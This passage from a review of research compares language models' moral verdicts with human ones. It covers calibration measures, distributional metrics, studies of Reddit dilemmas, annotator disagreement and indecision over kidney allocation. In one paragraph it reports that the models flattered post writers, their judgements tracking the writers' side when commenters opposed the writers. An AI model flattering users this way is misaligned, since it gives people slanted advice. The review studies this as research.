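The objection has some merit, but it does not refute the result. With only 30 pairs of items, the confidence interval around the remaining gap of 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible both with no gap and with one as large as the original. If models do worse on contested items because those items are harder, adjusting for human disagreement may also remove part of a real effect, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge. Schröder and colleagues had also told both people and models that some behaviours would seem strange and that these were not errors. And a campaign to free rightfully convicted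 prisoners is easy to understand, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it almost exactly as highly as a campaign to free innocent ones.

The 72 coherent rewrites are better evidence about current models, since they test GPT-5 on sentences that people understand. But they do not directly replicate the work of Schröder and colleagues, who chose changes that keep the text nearly identical, where a model that relies on familiar wording should fail. Testing this year's models on near-identical pairs without mosquitoes would be more informative than further analysis of the old items.

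### Responding to the wrong things, or too strongly

A model's ratings can differ from people's because they depend on different features of an act or because they depend more or less strongly on the same features. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) proposes a separate measure for each. The work concerns hateful comments on social media rather than dilemmas. Forty language models rated 3,032 comments from −5 (strongly harmful to the group the comment is about) to 5 (strongly supportive), and Chun compared their ratings with those of human annotators across 50 target categories.

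The method first scores each comment on six moral dimensions from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise, such as care, loyalty and purity. For each category it then estimates how strongly each dimension predicts the human ratings, which gives a list of six numbers, R. It does the same for a model, which gives C. *Moral orientation fit* compares the directions of the two lists:

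orientation fit = ½ × (1 + R·C / (|R| |C|)).

R·C is the sum of the products of matching numbers in R and C, and |R| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in R. The fit is 1 if a model gives the six dimensions the same relative weights as people do and 0 if its weights point the opposite way. *Vector RMSE*, the measure of calibration error, is the square root of the average squared difference between matching numbers in R and C.

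Suppose, for example, that people's ratings depend on just two dimensions, care with weight 0.6 and purity with weight 0.2. Model A has weights of 0.9 and 0.3. Its orientation fit is 1 because its weights are in the same proportion as people's, but its calibration error is about 0.22 because each weight is 50% larger. Model B has the weights reversed, 0.2 for care and 0.6 for purity, so its orientation fit is only 0.8.

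The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can correct Model A by scaling its scores down, just as adding 2 to the ratings 1, 4, 7 and 10 and then dividing by 1.5 gives people's ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Rescaling cannot correct Model B, for which Chun recommends further training on the categories where the orientation is wrong.

However, the second measure, calibration error, does not isolate strength, because it also grows when the direction of the weights is wrong. Model B's weights have the same overall length as people's, so it reacts just as strongly, yet its calibration error is 0.4, nearly twice Model A's. Comparing the length of a model's list of weights with the length of people's would separate strength from direction more cleanly.

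This also complicates Chun's main finding, that orientation and calibration go together in people but are more separable in models. Calibration error fell by 1.32 for each unit of orientation fit among human annotators, and by only 0.27 among models. But orientation explained 56% of the variation in calibration error among people and 76% among models. The error changes less with orientation in models but follows it more closely, which is hard to reconcile with the two being more separable.

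A model can score well overall and still fail on a particular topic. Of 13 models that looked well aligned in their median category, 12 had at least one category where calibration error was low but orientation was poor. Among the commercial models, these cases were concentrated in politics. With about 50 categories per model, it is unsurprising to find at least one such case, and some may be due to chance. Anyone choosing a model to moderate political comments would still benefit from checking that category separately.

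### One average, many opinions

A model can match an average rating that nobody gave. Suppose everyone in one town rates an act 0, while in another town half the residents rate it −4 and half rate it 4. The average is 0 in both towns, so a model that answers 0 gets a perfect score in both, even though its answer is four points away from every resident's rating in the second.

In a less extreme case, from the reworded items, people gave an average rating of −0.01 to a politician who used federal tax money to build an extension on his city. The standard deviation was 2.64 on a scale from −4 to 4, so many of them had clear views that cancelled out. In a correlation or average error based on these means, the item counts as neutral, and only a comparison of whole distributions would show that people disagreed.

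Like majority labels, averages leave out most individual variation, so a model can look better at predicting people than it is. A model that gave exactly the human average for every item in the study by Schröder and colleagues would have a correlation of 1 with the averages. Its correlation with individual participants' ratings would be about .87 on the original items and only about .49 on the reworded ones, where people disagreed more and the items differed less from one another. Dillion and colleagues (2023) gave a similar caution about their own correlation of .95, noting that any one language model can act as only a single participant.

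## Matching the spread of human answers

*Distributional alignment* is how closely a model's share of each verdict matches the share among people. To measure it, a researcher collects many verdicts on each item from both people and the model, then compares the shares without first reducing the human answers to a majority label or an average. A model that always answers 0 would match a town where everyone rates the act 0, but not a town split between −4 and 4.

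With two possible verdicts, the simplest measure is the absolute difference in shares, such as the gap of 0.26 in the sister's case. The average difference over all items is a score where 0 is perfect. This score can rank models in the opposite order from majority agreement. Suppose that 90%, 60% and 52% of people give the majority verdict on three dilemmas. Model A always gives the majority verdict, and Model B gives each verdict as often as people do.

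| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Majority agreement | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 60% | 52% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 52% | 67% | 0 |

*How often people and two models give the majority verdict, and how the models score.*

Model A misses the human shares by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.48, or 0.33 on average. Model B matches the shares exactly, but in any single run it gives the majority label with probability 0.90, 0.60 or 0.52, or 0.67 on average. Scoring models by majority agreement therefore rewards developers for making a model give the same answer every time, even where people are almost evenly divided.

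The conflict partly depends on how the researcher scores agreement. If the researcher runs Model B many times and takes its most common verdict, Model B also matches all three labels. But this may take many runs. With 31 runs on the third dilemma, the minority verdict is still the most common one about 41% of the time.

### Distances for more than two verdicts

With more than two possible verdicts, researchers often use *total variation*:

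TV = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|.

Here p_k is the share of people who give verdict k and q_k is the model's share. If people split 50/30/20 over three verdicts and a model splits 70/30/0, TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the human split. With two verdicts, TV equals the absolute difference in shares. TV suits verdicts with no natural order, such as the Reddit forum's five rulings.

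*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, m_k = (p_k + q_k) / 2:

JSD = ½ × Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ × Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k).

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 to 1 and is more sensitive to rare verdicts than total variation distance (TV). TV is 0.05 both when people accept an act 50% of the time and a model accepts it 55% of the time, and when nobody accepts the act and the model accepts it 5% of the time. The JSD is about 14 times as large in the second case, so it is the better choice for detecting when a model never expresses a view some people hold, or expresses one that nobody holds.

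*Cross-entropy*, −Σ p_k ln q_k, is 0.90 in the sister's case, where people split 64 to 36 and the model 90 to 10. A model that always accepted her refusal would have an infinite cross-entropy, because it gives no probability to a verdict that 36% of people reached. Developers can train a model directly on this measure. Even a model that matched the split exactly would score 0.65, the lowest possible value in this case, so a cross-entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the minimum.

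In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) estimated such a minimum for an earlier collection from the same forum, with 32,766 posts and about 627,000 rulings. Their estimate was 0.74, the score of an ideal predictor given the true shares of rulings for each post but not which people happened to comment. Their best trained model scored 1.03, and a uniform guess over the five rulings scored 1.61. Predicting the forum's overall shares for every post would score roughly 1.13, and the trained model covered only about a quarter of the distance from there to the minimum. It covered two thirds of the distance from the uniform guess, but that is a weak baseline.

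None of these measures uses the order of the answers. Suppose that half of people rate an act 1 on a five-point scale and half rate it 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average and no person. Another model splits its answers evenly between 2 and 4. By total variation both are as far from people as possible, with a TV of 1, because neither ever gives an answer that a person gave. *Wasserstein distance* separates them by counting how far the answers would have to move:

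W = Σ |F_k − G_k|.

F_k and G_k are the shares of human and model answers at or below point k, and the sum runs over every point except the last. For the model that always answers 3, each answer has to move two points, so W is 2. For the model that answers 2 or 4, each has to move one point, so W is 1. Because it measures how far answers have to move, Wasserstein distance is the natural choice for graded ratings, provided the steps on the scale are about equally large.

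### Getting a distribution out of a model

The human distribution comes from many people's answers, but a researcher has to produce a comparable distribution from a single model. The method they use can affect the result more than the choice of model.

Repeated sampling, which means sending the model the same question many times, comes closest to what a population of users would see. If the model answers in one word, the researcher can instead read its probabilities for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which give the shares that endless sampling at temperature 1 would produce. If it writes out its reasoning first, the researcher still has to sample. The researcher can also ask the model for 30 answers in one reply, or ask it to estimate the split, with a reply such as "acceptable 65%, unacceptable 35%".

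*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three of these methods. The models had to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or the people of a given country answered opinion surveys, and how likely readers were to choose to read particular books.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated split | 0.23 | 0.24 |
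| String of 30 answers | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 |

*Average total variation from the human shares, from Meister and colleagues; lower is better.*

Judged by their token probabilities, both models did worse than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.36 without any information about people. Both put most of their probability on one or two options. The same thing happened in a simpler test, where the prompt gave the chance that a biased coin lands heads and the model had to simulate the toss. Raising the temperature to flatten the probabilities improved GPT-4's score to 0.27 but barely helped Llama.

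Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses estimated splits because they scored best in this comparison. But for moral questions, an estimated split shows how well a model predicts people's verdicts, not which verdicts it gives. If a model finds the sister's refusal acceptable in 97 of 100 runs but estimates that 65% of the forum would agree, its gap is 0.33 by repeated sampling and 0.01 by estimated split. A user who asks the model for advice will almost always be told that the refusal is acceptable, however accurate the estimate is.

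People are not especially good at estimating how others' answers split either. On the survey and book questions, crowd workers' guesses were off by 0.25 and GPT-4's by 0.20. Meister and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about other people's opinions.

Giving the model a different persona in each run can also widen the spread, but the variety comes from how the model portrays each group. In the book survey, 12% of real Democrats said they were very likely to read a given book, while models playing Democrats gave that answer 25% of the time. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced the error considerably.

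Using a panel of different models also spreads the answers. If one model always accepts an act and another always condemns it, together they give an even split. The gap between people and a panel's average share can never be larger than the average gap of its members, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A panel therefore always does at least as well as its average member on this measure, so the fair comparison is with its best member. Panels add spread only if their members disagree. Machidon found that leading 2025 models agreed with one another even more closely than human annotators did, so a panel of them would add little.

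### Training and the loss of spread

One likely cause of the narrow spread is *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a *base model* into an assistant. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it has to give some probability to every view that appears in its training data. Instruction tuning rewards preferred replies, which shifts probability towards one kind of answer.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas about trains and self-driving cars. Their score measures how much better a model does than a uniform guess:

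S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform guess)).

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. For the sister, a uniform guess misses by only 0.14, so a model that accepts her refusal 90% of the time would score about −86. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average miss across a dataset to avoid dividing by zero on evenly split items. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. The leading models did better on ordinary opinion surveys than on the self-driving car dilemmas.

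Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and tuning lowered the score once normalised entropy passed about 0.8. This entropy measures the spread of answers, from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all answers are equally common). For a question with two options, 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24, so the sister's case is in the range where tuning lowers the score.

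Hu and colleagues read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to estimate the split, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Since estimated splits gave tuned models much better scores than token probabilities did, the tuned models' own verdicts have probably lost more spread than these results suggest. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and OpenAI's o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

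### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

The main study of spread in moral verdicts is by Russo and colleagues, and is also the source of the sister's case. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and then check each one three times for resemblance to the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma.

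Rewriting also reduced flattery. On the original posts, the models' judgements were close to the commenters' when more than 90% of commenters supported the writer, but much further away when more than 90% opposed the writer. After rewriting, the gap was nearly the same in both cases. This makes the test of moral judgement cleaner, but users who ask a chatbot for advice tell their own side of the story, much like the writers of the original posts. The results may therefore slightly overstate how well the models would match human judgement when giving real advice.

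Russo and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They measured the absolute difference between the shares of "acceptable" verdicts given by models and by humans. GPT models were off by about 0.25 on average and Claude models by about 0.28, and giving the models personas did not improve on the best of them. A panel of all the models was off by 0.22. Averaging guarantees that a panel does at least as well as its average member, but this one was only slightly better than o1, which was off by 0.23.

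The gap was small where more than 90% of commenters agreed. It rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. Russo and colleagues conclude that models often defaulted to one dominant verdict. A model with a gap of 0.34 on an evenly split dilemma gives the same verdict in 84% of its runs.

Overall, the typical GPT model did no better than two simple strategies would have. The dilemmas are divided almost equally among five levels of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%. A model that always sided with the majority would miss the human split by about 0.45 at the lowest level and 0.05 at the highest, or 0.25 on average. A model that answered exactly half and half on every dilemma would also miss by 0.25 on average, with errors of about 0.05 at the lowest level and 0.45 at the highest.

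This also means that much of the rise in error on divided cases is automatic, because any model that mostly repeats one verdict will have a higher error as opinions approach an even split, even if it always picks the more popular side. The GPT models had a lower error than an always-majority model at the lowest level of agreement (0.34 against 0.45). Since their overall average was the same, they must have done slightly worse on the clearer cases (about 0.23 against 0.20).

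The study also compared the values people and models mentioned in their rationales. A language model extracted 3,783 different value expressions, and Russo and colleagues grouped them into 60 values with the help of clustering software, GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

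The grouping is partly a matter of judgement. The software's initial clusters overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 (the maximum is 1), although four of the five reviewers settled on the same 60 values. Russo and colleagues also list the values that people mention disproportionately often, and this list is hard to reconcile with their main result. The first value on it, inclusivity, is only 41% more frequent among people. Yet the values outside the models' top ten make up about 65% of human mentions and 18% of the models', so on average they should be about three and a half times as common among people. Counting raw mentions instead of shares could explain the difference, if models name more values in each rationale.

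### How much of the gap is noise

A short calculation gives the noise floor for these data, the gap that even a perfect model would show. Suppose that a model accepts an act exactly as often as the forum's whole readership would, and that n commenters and n runs of the model each give a random sample of verdicts. If the true share is p, the average absolute difference between the two samples is about

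√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The second root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two shares. The first, about 0.80, converts it to an average absolute difference. For an even split and 32 verdicts on each side, this gives

0.80 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 32) = 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10.

The floor is about 0.06 at a 90 to 10 split and averages about 0.08 across the five levels of consensus. Unlimited runs of the model would lower the floor for an even split only to 0.07, because the 32 human verdicts would still be a sample.

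The GPT models' gap of 0.34 on divided dilemmas is well above the floor of 0.10 expected from chance at an even split, so chance can't explain it. But the calculation of that floor assumes that commenters judge independently, and forum commenters can read each other's verdicts. If early agreement discourages dissent, 32 comments carry less information than 32 independent opinions. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between commenters' verdicts would raise the floor to about 0.13. The commenters also chose which posts to answer, and a larger sample of the same volunteers would not correct for that.

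The missing rulings could matter more. Russo and colleagues report that the two verdicts they kept made up 98.6% of all comments. In older data from the same forum, Lourie and colleagues found that only 84% of rulings blamed one side alone, while 9% blamed nobody, 5% blamed everybody and 2% asked for more information. If 40 of 100 commenters blame the brother, 30 blame the sister, 25 blame nobody and 5 blame both, dropping the last two groups leaves 57% who accept the sister's refusal. Counting "nobody" as acceptable and "both" as unacceptable gives 65%, which is 8 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the noise floor.

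The published shares add to the doubt. Russo and colleagues report that 63% of comments found the writer in the wrong and 27% found the writer in the right, which would leave 10% for the other rulings instead of 1.4%. An earlier version of the paper has the same two figures the other way round. That order is more plausible, since 54% of the rulings in the older data blamed only the other party and 30% blamed only the writer. In the earlier version, Russo and colleagues also reported that when models fell back on one verdict in divided cases, it was usually "acceptable".

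Even an exact match of shares can miss important features of human answers. Part of a split may come from people who could not make up their minds, which researchers have studied using choices between kidney patients. A model can also match the overall split while misrepresenting the groups within it, or match the split on every item without its combinations of answers resembling those of any set of people. Someone with strict views on family duty will probably condemn both the sister and a son who never visits his mother, but separate runs of a model don't link one verdict to the next in this way.

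### Steering models with sampled values

To widen the spread, Russo and colleagues developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, which gives the model a different set of values in each run. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human rationales.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, draw a variant of these frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of shares. A setting called α controls how close the variant stays to the overall frequencies.
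3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there are human verdicts. A profile might give autonomy a weight of 0.5, care 0.3 and honesty 0.2.
4. Send the dilemma once with each profile and instruct the model to judge by those values.

The model will probably acquit the sister in a run that emphasises autonomy, but may condemn her in one that emphasises family solidarity. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model still has to infer what each value implies for the case.

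The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The models' ten most frequent values dropped from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. Random variety alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the same sampling method produced none when the researchers replaced the 60 values with the six broad categories of moral foundations theory.

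The gain is large enough to need checking against the noise floor. The method's average gap of 8 points is about what a perfect model would get, so on this measure it matches the forum as well as a second set of commenters would. That would be remarkable, since it uses only the topic and the values people typically mention. The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is even harder to explain. Even a fair coin, tossed 32 times for each of these dilemmas, would miss the human share by 8 or 9 points on average. A model would have to give almost exactly 16 acceptances in every 32 runs to get down to 5. Averaging several repeats of the experiment before comparing the shares could produce a gap that small, but Russo and colleagues do not describe doing this.

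The choice of α may also have helped. They tried five settings and used the best, α = 10. The gap was 18 points at α = 1 and 14 at α = 50, so the result depends heavily on this choice, which they appear to have made using the same dilemmas. The fairer test used 300 other posts that played no part in building the list of values. The gap there fell from 24 points to 11, which is a substantial improvement and, unlike the 5-point figure, plausible.

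Someone who reads a single reply gains little from many runs, so Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into one answer that presents different points of view. In a test, 100 people rated these answers higher for reflecting multiple perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them overall in 51.6% of 500 comparisons. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant, but chance alone would often produce a margin that large in 500 comparisons.

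### Newer models

Most of the ten models date from 2024, and there seems to be no replication of the study on 2026 models. The closest recent evidence comes from outside morality. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and personality surveys. It used Wasserstein distance and estimated a noise floor by repeatedly resampling the human answers. Even the best score on each task was on average 4.6 times the floor.

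The models' answers still varied less than people's. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's answers was 53% of the human figure, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude Opus 5 was closest to the human averages among the seven models for which Huang and colleagues report both figures. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, had 93% of the human spread and ranked second for matching distributions, but only 18th for predicting individuals.

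Most of these tasks ask the model to predict a particular person's answer, and a model that does this well should vary its answers less than people do. Suppose a model has to guess each commenter's verdict on the sister without knowing anything about the commenters. If it always guesses "acceptable", it is right 64% of the time. If it guesses at the human rates, it matches the spread but is right only 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time. Some of the missing spread in these results may therefore come from asking the models to predict individuals. Repeatedly asking the same models for their own moral verdicts would avoid this problem.

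## Moral disagreement, annotator error and indecision

If 64 of 100 annotators accept the sister's refusal to pay and 36 condemn it, a measure of distributional alignment rewards a model for condemning her 36% of the time. That makes sense if the 36 hold a different moral view, but less sense if many of them misread the story, ticked a box at random, or could not decide and had to choose something.

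### Four sources of a split

Annotators may hold *different values*. Two can agree on every fact about the sister, but only one may believe that siblings owe each other help with an education. They may *read the facts differently*. If one takes "I'll see what I can do" as a promise and the other takes it as politeness, they would agree on the verdict if they agreed on what the words meant. An annotator may be *careless* because the story is long and the job pays by the item. Or an annotator may be *undecided*, weighing the rent the brother once paid against the two courses he abandoned, and tick "acceptable" only because the form has no third option.

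*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) divides disagreement more simply into noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear instructions and other mistakes, and signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experiences. The expected mix depends on the task. Counting how often "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the annotator's background, and moral verdicts surely do too. Using detailed rules to force agreement on such tasks can produce strange results. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a coding scheme for television violence that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Indecision fits neither label well, since an undecided annotator has made no mistake but has no settled view to record.

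Extra questions to the same annotators would help tell the four sources apart.

| Source | Same question a month later | Comprehension check | Stated reason | "Undecided" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Same verdict | Passes | Appeals to a value | Seldom chosen |
| Different reading | Usually the same verdict | Answers differ from other people's | Cites a different fact | Seldom chosen |
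| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Often fails | Missing or beside the point | Chosen haphazardly |
| Indecision | Verdict often changes | Passes | Gives both sides | Often chosen |

*What each source of a split would typically look like in the data.*

Repeat questions also give a rough estimate of how many annotators are wavering. Suppose that all 100 annotators judge the sister twice, that the split is about 64 to 36 both times, and that 15 people change their verdict. If those who waver are equally likely to give either verdict each time, about half of them will give the same verdict twice, so there must be about 30 of them. They supply about 15 of the acceptances and 15 of the condemnations. The other 70 people have settled views and split about 49 to 21, or 70% to 30%. A model that matched the original 64 to 36 exactly would then be partly matching random answers. The repeat answers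 alone would not show whether the 30 were careless or undecided, so the other columns are needed too.

### Inferring a hidden correct answer

Most datasets contain only the verdicts. Researchers can still try to work out from these which annotators make mistakes, usually with a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one correct answer, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has fixed rates of error. It then estimates both together:

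1. Give each item a provisional answer, such as the majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's verdicts with the provisional answers. This fills in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the annotator gives each verdict for each correct answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For step 3, the probability that the correct answer to an item is k is proportional to

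π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × … × θ_J(k, y_J).

Here π_k is how common answer k is overall, y_j is the verdict of annotator j, and θ_j(k, y_j) is how often that annotator gives this verdict when the correct answer is k. Suppose both answers are equally common. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time call an act acceptable, and a third, who is right 95% of the time, calls it wrong. "Acceptable" gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and "wrong" gets 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability of "wrong" is 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, so the method returns "wrong" even though the majority said "acceptable".

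This is a sensible way to combine labels from people who count Susans. Its main premise is harder to apply to moral verdicts, because the method has no category for an annotator who disagrees with the others but is not mistaken.

Suppose five annotators judge 100 items. All five agree on 60 of them, calling 20 acceptable and 40 wrong. The other 40 items are about people who refuse money to relatives. Four annotators accept every refusal, and the fifth, who grew up in a family where the eldest pays for the younger ones, condemns every refusal. The method will settle on the four's answers and estimate that the fifth annotator recognises all 40 of the wrong acts but only 20 of the 60 acceptable ones. Her *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two rates, is (100% + 33%) / 2, or 67%. An annotator who reads one item in three and tosses a coin for the rest has the same expected balanced accuracy.

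The full confusion matrix still shows a difference, since the fifth annotator's supposed errors all run in the same direction while the careless annotator's run both ways. But a ranking by accuracy places them equally, even though only she would give the same 100 answers next month. Her score also depends on who else the researcher recruited. With four people from families like hers and one from the other side, the inferred answers to the 40 items would flip and she would score 100%.

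Like the noise-floor estimate for the forum, the standard method assumes that annotators judge independently. Suppose three annotators, each right 80% of the time, all judge an act acceptable. If the two possible answers are equally common overall, the formula gives a 98% probability that "acceptable" is correct. If the three agree because they share an upbringing, that probability should be closer to 80%.

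### Ranking models against annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a version of this method in the largest comparison of its kind. They combined tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators, Reddit comments labelled by six trained coders, and news passages labelled by 654 crowd workers, for a total of over 250,000 annotations on more than 100,000 texts.

In this task, people and models marked which of five moral foundations a text expressed (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity), without making a moral judgement of their own. For example, a post that urges people to respect their elders expresses authority, whether or not the annotator thinks elders deserve respect. A model could therefore label the sister's story correctly and still give her bad advice.

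For each moral foundation, Skorski and Landowska assumed that a text either expresses it or does not. They estimated how often each annotator misses the foundation and how often each sees it where it is absent. Their method is *Bayesian*, meaning that it starts with a prior belief, here a weak one that annotators are right more often than wrong, and revises it with the data. To rank a language model, they added it as one more annotator and compared its balanced accuracy with the human annotators'.

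The paper's main finding is that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically rank in the top 25% of annotators. Across the five foundations and three collections, the models were at or above the 75th percentile in 38 of 45 comparisons. But DeepSeek and Llama ranked last, at the 14th percentile, when each was compared with six people on judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content at all. GPT-5 mini, for which the paper gives results only on the news passages, was below the median on three of the five foundations. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content and people missed 52.7%, but the models more often identified moral content where there was none (16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people).

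Part of the models' advantage may come from the method. Once a model is added as an annotator, its labels help determine what counts as correct. The news passages have only about 1.3 human annotations each, so the model supplies more than 40% of the evidence on a typical passage. None of the three main models ranked below the 75th percentile on any foundation in the news collection.

Inferring the truth from people who supposedly miss half of it is also odd. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert about selected posts where a model had marked much more than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the model. In one of these posts, which asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", Claude marked care, fairness and authority, while no human annotator marked anything. One expert's opinion on selected cases is weak support, and people could reasonably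 disagree about whether Claude noticed something in the post or read it into the post. The researchers' software can account for annotators' backgrounds, which might separate systematic differences from errors, but they had too little demographic data to use this feature.

### A consensus without people

The same method works with models in place of annotators. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 42,501 dilemmas from the forum where the sister's case appeared. Several language models scored the act in each dilemma from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it was under five approaches, including utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences) and deontology (which judges them by duties and rules). The researchers then used an adapted Dawid-Skene procedure to estimate the probability that each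 act was acceptable, giving more weight to models whose scores clearly separated the acts that the group accepted from those that it rejected.

The weighting limits how much an uninformative model can distort the consensus. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1. With simple averaging, the fake model agreed with the consensus more closely than any real model did, presumably because extreme scores pull an average further than the moderate scores real models tend to give. With weighting, it had little influence.

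They then retrained models that departed from the consensus, adjusting little more than the internal representations of words such as "deontology". With four models in the group, Llama2-13B's agreement rose from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. These are F1 scores, which run to 100 and penalise both missed and extra verdicts of "acceptable". When the group consisted of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, retraining Llama2-7B reduced its agreement.

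Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence, not correctness, and that a plausible alternative view differs from a conceptual misunderstanding. But their procedure measures only distance from the group, so it cannot distinguish the two. They take successful retraining as evidence that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. Successful retraining shows that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a consistent prejudice would have one too. They use no human verdicts at any stage, so their result does not measure agreement with people.

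### Who gets the kidney?

None of these methods lets annotators record that they cannot decide. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied indecision directly, using choices that earlier researchers had put to people. In these choices, two patients need the one available kidney, and the patient who does not get it will probably die within a year.

In the main experiment, each patient has an age, a number of drinks per day before diagnosis and a number of dependent children. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differ in only one respect. The other five involve a trade-off, such as a 90-year-old who didn't drink against a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times, with its earlier answers from that run available to it. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini and two of DeepSeek.

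Most models agreed with most people on age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less predictable on dependents, where Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. The models also varied their answers far less than people. People made the less common choice 17.31% of the time, compared with between 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the models.

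Except for GPT-4o's, which does not fit the published tables, the models' percentages match how often each model departed from *its own* usual choice, not from the human majority's. On the three pairs that differ only in dependents, Claude chose the patient with fewer dependents in 65%, 82% and 92% of runs. Those departures from the human majority alone make up about 17% of all its choices, roughly the same as people's rate. So the low percentages show that the models choose consistently, but their usual choices may still differ from the human majority's.

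Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o still made its less common choice under 4% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues report that, on the same two pairs, most models reversed the answers they gave at a temperature of 1 when it was set to either 0 or 2. Since 1 lies between those settings, a mix-up of two table rows seems likelier than an effect of temperature.

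Two further experiments suggest that the models often had settled priorities that people did not share. One compared eight patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. People usually put youth ahead of light drinking, and many models did the reverse. The DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. The other experiment used choices that had divided people before. Models and people agreed when one patient was better on every count, but on the contested choices most models often picked the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and less to time on the waiting list.

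### A coin as the third option

A forced choice between two patients hides indecision, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third option. People chose it at similar rates across the pairs. Models hardly ever chose it, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it much less often than people did.

The wording could be the cause, because someone who chooses the coin may not be undecided. They may be quite sure that two patients have equal claims and that a lottery is the fair way to choose. The researchers therefore tried four alternatives to the coin as the third option: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, and that the respondent needs more information. The wording affected the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models still rarely chose the third option. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o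 and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish.

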